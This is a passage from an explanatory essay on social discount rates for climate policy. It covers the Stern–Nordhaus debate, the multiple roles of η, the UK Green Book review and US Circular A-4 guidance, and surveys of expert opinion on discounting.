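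Stern chose his numbers on ethical grounds. If everyone's well-being has equal weight, as Harsanyi thought, a person's date of birth is no reason to discount their suffering. Stern set δ at 0.1% rather than zero only to allow for the chance that humanity won't survive, and that rate implies about a 10% chance of extinction within a century.

The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that morality allows people to put themselves and those close to them ahead of strangers, so each generation may favour itself to some extent. The economist Partha Dasgupta accepted Stern's low δ but thought that η = 1 would require too much sacrifice from the present generation. If capital earns 4% a year and technology never improves, a society that saves a fraction s of its income grows by 4s% a year. On the best plan, the discount rate equals the return on capital, so with Stern's values growth must be 3.9%, which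 requires saving 97.5% of income. With η = 3, the required saving rate is 32.5%.

The absurd conclusion that people should live on a fortieth of their income comes in large part from leaving out technology. Stern's values imply saving about 30% of income in a standard growth model where technology raises incomes by 2% a year, population is constant, capital earns 30% of income, and 5% of capital wears out each year.

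Nordhaus gave an example that is harder to answer. Suppose scientists discover a fault in the climate that will reduce consumption by 0.1% every year from 2200 onwards, for ever. At η = 1, losing 0.1% of consumption lowers utility by 0.001 units however rich people are. Discounting these losses at 0.1% a year and adding them up gives about 0.82 units, the same loss as giving up 56% of one year's world consumption today. Stern's values therefore imply that it is worth giving up as much as that to fix a tiny problem that starts two centuries from now. A defender can reply that a small loss that never ends is not tiny in total, but many people will still feel that something has gone wrong.

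Nordhaus instead chose δ and η so that his model's discount rate matched the return people earn on capital. He accused Stern of taking the view of a world planner, "perhaps stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". His other argument doesn't depend on respecting people's choices. If capital earns 5.5% a year, the $50,000 that the policy costs would grow to about $12 million in 100 years. The people the policy is meant to help would much rather have that money than be spared $1 million of damage.

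That argument is strong if somebody will invest the money and leave it alone for a century. If today's taxpayers would spend it instead, future people get nothing. Market returns also come from choices that living people make, mostly about their own lives, and those choices are little evidence of what they owe to people who can't take part in the market.

Observed behaviour doesn't determine η either. A return of 5.5% with 2% growth fits δ = 1.5% and η = 2, but fits δ = 0.1% and η = 2.7 equally well. The two pairs give the same discount rate but imply different values for how much more a dollar matters to a poor person than to a rich one. When Nordhaus made a similar adjustment, combining Stern's δ with η = 3, DICE's recommended carbon price returned to roughly its original level.

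There is also more than one market return. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, put the return on inflation-linked British government bonds at about 2% and estimated that shares earn about 5 percentage points more. An official who wants to follow the market must decide which of these returns is relevant to a flood barrier. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget*, which criticise American proposals from 2023, describe the discount rate as a normative choice by the analyst.

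Broome has suggested a way to avoid part of the dispute. In a 2020 lecture he argued that the world could control climate change without any generation making a sacrifice, if public borrowing paid for the work. If every generation gains, the policy is better by the Pareto condition, whatever δ and η are. But climate policies change which people are born. Broome says that common notions of efficiency fail when the policies being compared lead to different people being born, and that the new notion he offers in their place has less practical significance. Officials also can't use the argument to decide how much to spend on a project that does require a sacrifice.

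### Three jobs for one number

In the Ramsey rule, η represents aversion to inequality between earlier and later years. Economists also use it for aversion to inequality between people and for aversion to risk. The amounts $20,000 and $80,000 could be the two results of a coin toss, the incomes of two people, or one person's income in two different decades. If pure time preference is zero, η = 1 makes the pair as good as $40,000 for certain, for each person, or in each decade. With η = 2, the equivalent amount is $32,000 in all three cases.

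A person could easily want a different answer each time. A medical student may be happy to live on $20,000 now and $80,000 later but hate to toss a coin for the two incomes. A voter may think the coin toss is fine for anyone who wants it, but unfair for one neighbour to have four times as much as another.

A single value of η also fits financial data badly. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott found in 1985 that American shares had earned about 6 percentage points a year more than safe assets, while their model, with η as high as 10, could explain a gap of at most 0.35 points. Yet if we ignore risk, η = 10 with 2% growth would imply a discount rate of at least 20%, far above the interest on any safe bond.

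Using one number, η, for everything can reverse its effect on policy. If people in 100 years are certain to be 7.4 times richer, a dollar then counts about 1/7.4 as much as a dollar today at η = 1 and 1/55 as much at η = 2, before any pure time preference. But if there is a 1% chance that they will instead be a tenth as rich as people today, the future dollar counts 0.99 × 1/7.4 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.23, at η = 1. At η = 2 it counts 0.99 × 1/55 + 0.01 × 100, which is slightly more than a dollar today. Raising η from 1 to 2 now gives the future more weight, because the 1% chance of poverty accounts for nearly all of the total at η = 2.

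Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a model in 1989 that separates risk from time by working backwards in two steps. Suppose someone has $40,000 now and will have either $20,000 or $80,000 later, with equal chances. The first step uses a number for risk to replace the gamble with an equally good certain amount. If that number is 2, the amount is $32,000. The second step uses a different number to combine the $40,000 now with the $32,000 later. If that number is 1, the result is as good as having about $35,800 in each period. David Anthoff and Johannes Emmerling treated inequality in a similar way in a 2019 article on climate damage. They first replaced the unequal incomes within each year with an equal income that would be as good, and then combined the years.

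Frank Ackerman, Elizabeth Stanton and Ramón Bueno put Epstein and Zin's method into DICE in 2013. In the modified model, the best policy was to cut emissions rapidly. This result depended a lot on the number for time but surprisingly little on the number for risk. The three researchers suspected that the number for risk mattered so little because DICE represented catastrophes poorly.

If the two numbers differ, a person generally cares about when they learn the result of a gamble, even if they can't use the information. With the numbers above, they would pay something to find out early. This violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem's assumption that a two-stage gamble is as good as its one-stage equivalent. Harsanyi's premises also count against separating risk from inequality between people, because they require society to be as averse to inequality as people are to risk. An official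 who uses three numbers therefore has to reject some of the axioms that made a utility function seem compulsory.

### What Britain and the United States tell their officials

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the British government's manual for comparing public projects, is mandatory for departments that propose significant spending. Before 2003, the Treasury based the discount rate on the return that money would have earned in the private sector. It then switched to the Ramsey rule, with an extra 1% for catastrophic risk, and used a headline rate of 3.5% for more than twenty years.

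In 2026, Freeman and Groom reviewed that rate at the Treasury's request. The table compares their recommendations with the old values.

| | Old value | Plausible range | Recommended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0% or 0.5% | 0.5% |
| η over time | 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.25 |
| η between people | 1.3 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Growth | 2% | 1% to 1.75% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare disasters | 0 | −1% to 0 | −0.5% |

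The old manual used different values of η for time and for income, and Freeman and Groom merged them mainly for simplicity. With η at 1.25, an extra pound counts about 2.4 times as much for one person as for someone with twice their income. Departments have applied these income weights inconsistently, and Freeman and Groom want their use to become routine.

The recommended values give a discount rate of 1.875%. Freeman and Groom warned against taking the Ramsey rule too literally and rounded this to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance. They then added one percentage point because most projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is already doing well. The method is therefore a compromise between Stern's approach and Nordhaus's. The higher η alone would have raised the rate by half a point, but slower growth and possible disasters lowered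 it by about 1.1 points, so the rate fell.

The Treasury updated its manual on 28 October 2026. University of York (2026) reports that the Treasury cut the headline rate to 3% and accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Under Freeman and Groom's full schedule, in which the rate falls further after 30 years, a benefit of £1 million in 100 years is worth about £78,000 today, compared with about £51,000 under the old schedule.

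Health has had its own, lower discount rate of 1.5%, which leaves out η. An extra year of life is assumed to benefit people just as much when they are twice as rich, even though they may get less from an extra pound. Freeman and Groom would rather use the standard rate and let the value of health in pounds rise as people get richer. If it rises by 2% a year, the results hardly change.

American guidance has relied more on markets. In 2003, Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for analysing regulations, told agencies to use discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The lower rate came from government bonds and the higher from private returns on capital. A revision in November 2023 replaced them with a default of 2.0%, up from 1.7% in the draft (Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). According to Bergeson and Hutton, the budget office estimated the new rate in almost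 the same way as in 2003, but with newer data.

The revision did use η for inequality between people, allowing agencies to weight costs and benefits by income with η = 1.4. A dollar then counted about 25 times as much for someone with a tenth of the income. This gave American officials a formula that looked ethical for comparing rich and poor people, but they still used a bond yield to compare people now with people later.

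In January 2025, an executive order directed the budget office to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version, which calls for agencies to describe who gains and who loses but includes no income weights. This changed η from 1.4 to, in effect, zero, and required no new argument about its value. Cordes, one of eight reviewers of the 2023 draft, still supports a revision, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

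### How much do experts agree?

Moritz Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed more than 200 experts on discounting, mostly economists, for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The experts recommended long-term discount rates ranging from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2% and an average of about 2.3%. More than three quarters found 2% acceptable, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%.

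They agreed much less about the reasons. For pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the average was 1.1%. For η, the median was 1 and the average 1.35, but answers ranged from 0 to 5. Most of the experts didn't follow the simple Ramsey rule. Putting their average answers and average growth forecast of 1.7% into the rule gives about 3.4%, a percentage point higher than the average rate they recommended.

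In a 2023 study, the same four researchers put similar questions to philosophers. Its title reports that philosophers and economists "agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons". Freeman and Groom's survey for the Treasury also found broad support for basing the rate on social welfare instead of private returns, and a view that η = 1 was too low.

This is more agreement than the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus might suggest, and an official who uses 2% as a risk-free rate can truthfully say that most experts accept it. But people can accept a rate as a reasonable compromise without thinking the ethical argument for it is sound. The agreement also helps less with income weights, because there is no bond yield to check η against.

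Ethical argument has probably had the most success with pure time preference, since many experts now accept a rate of zero or near zero. It has also made η = 0 hard to defend, since nearly everyone agrees that extra money does more for the poor, but it hasn't shown that an η of 1.25 is better than 1 or 1.5. Even within Freeman and Groom's plausible ranges, the lowest value of every term in their Ramsey rule gives a risk-free rate of 0%, and the highest values give about 3.1%. A benefit of £1 million in 100 years is worth £1 million today at the first rate and about £46,000 at the second.
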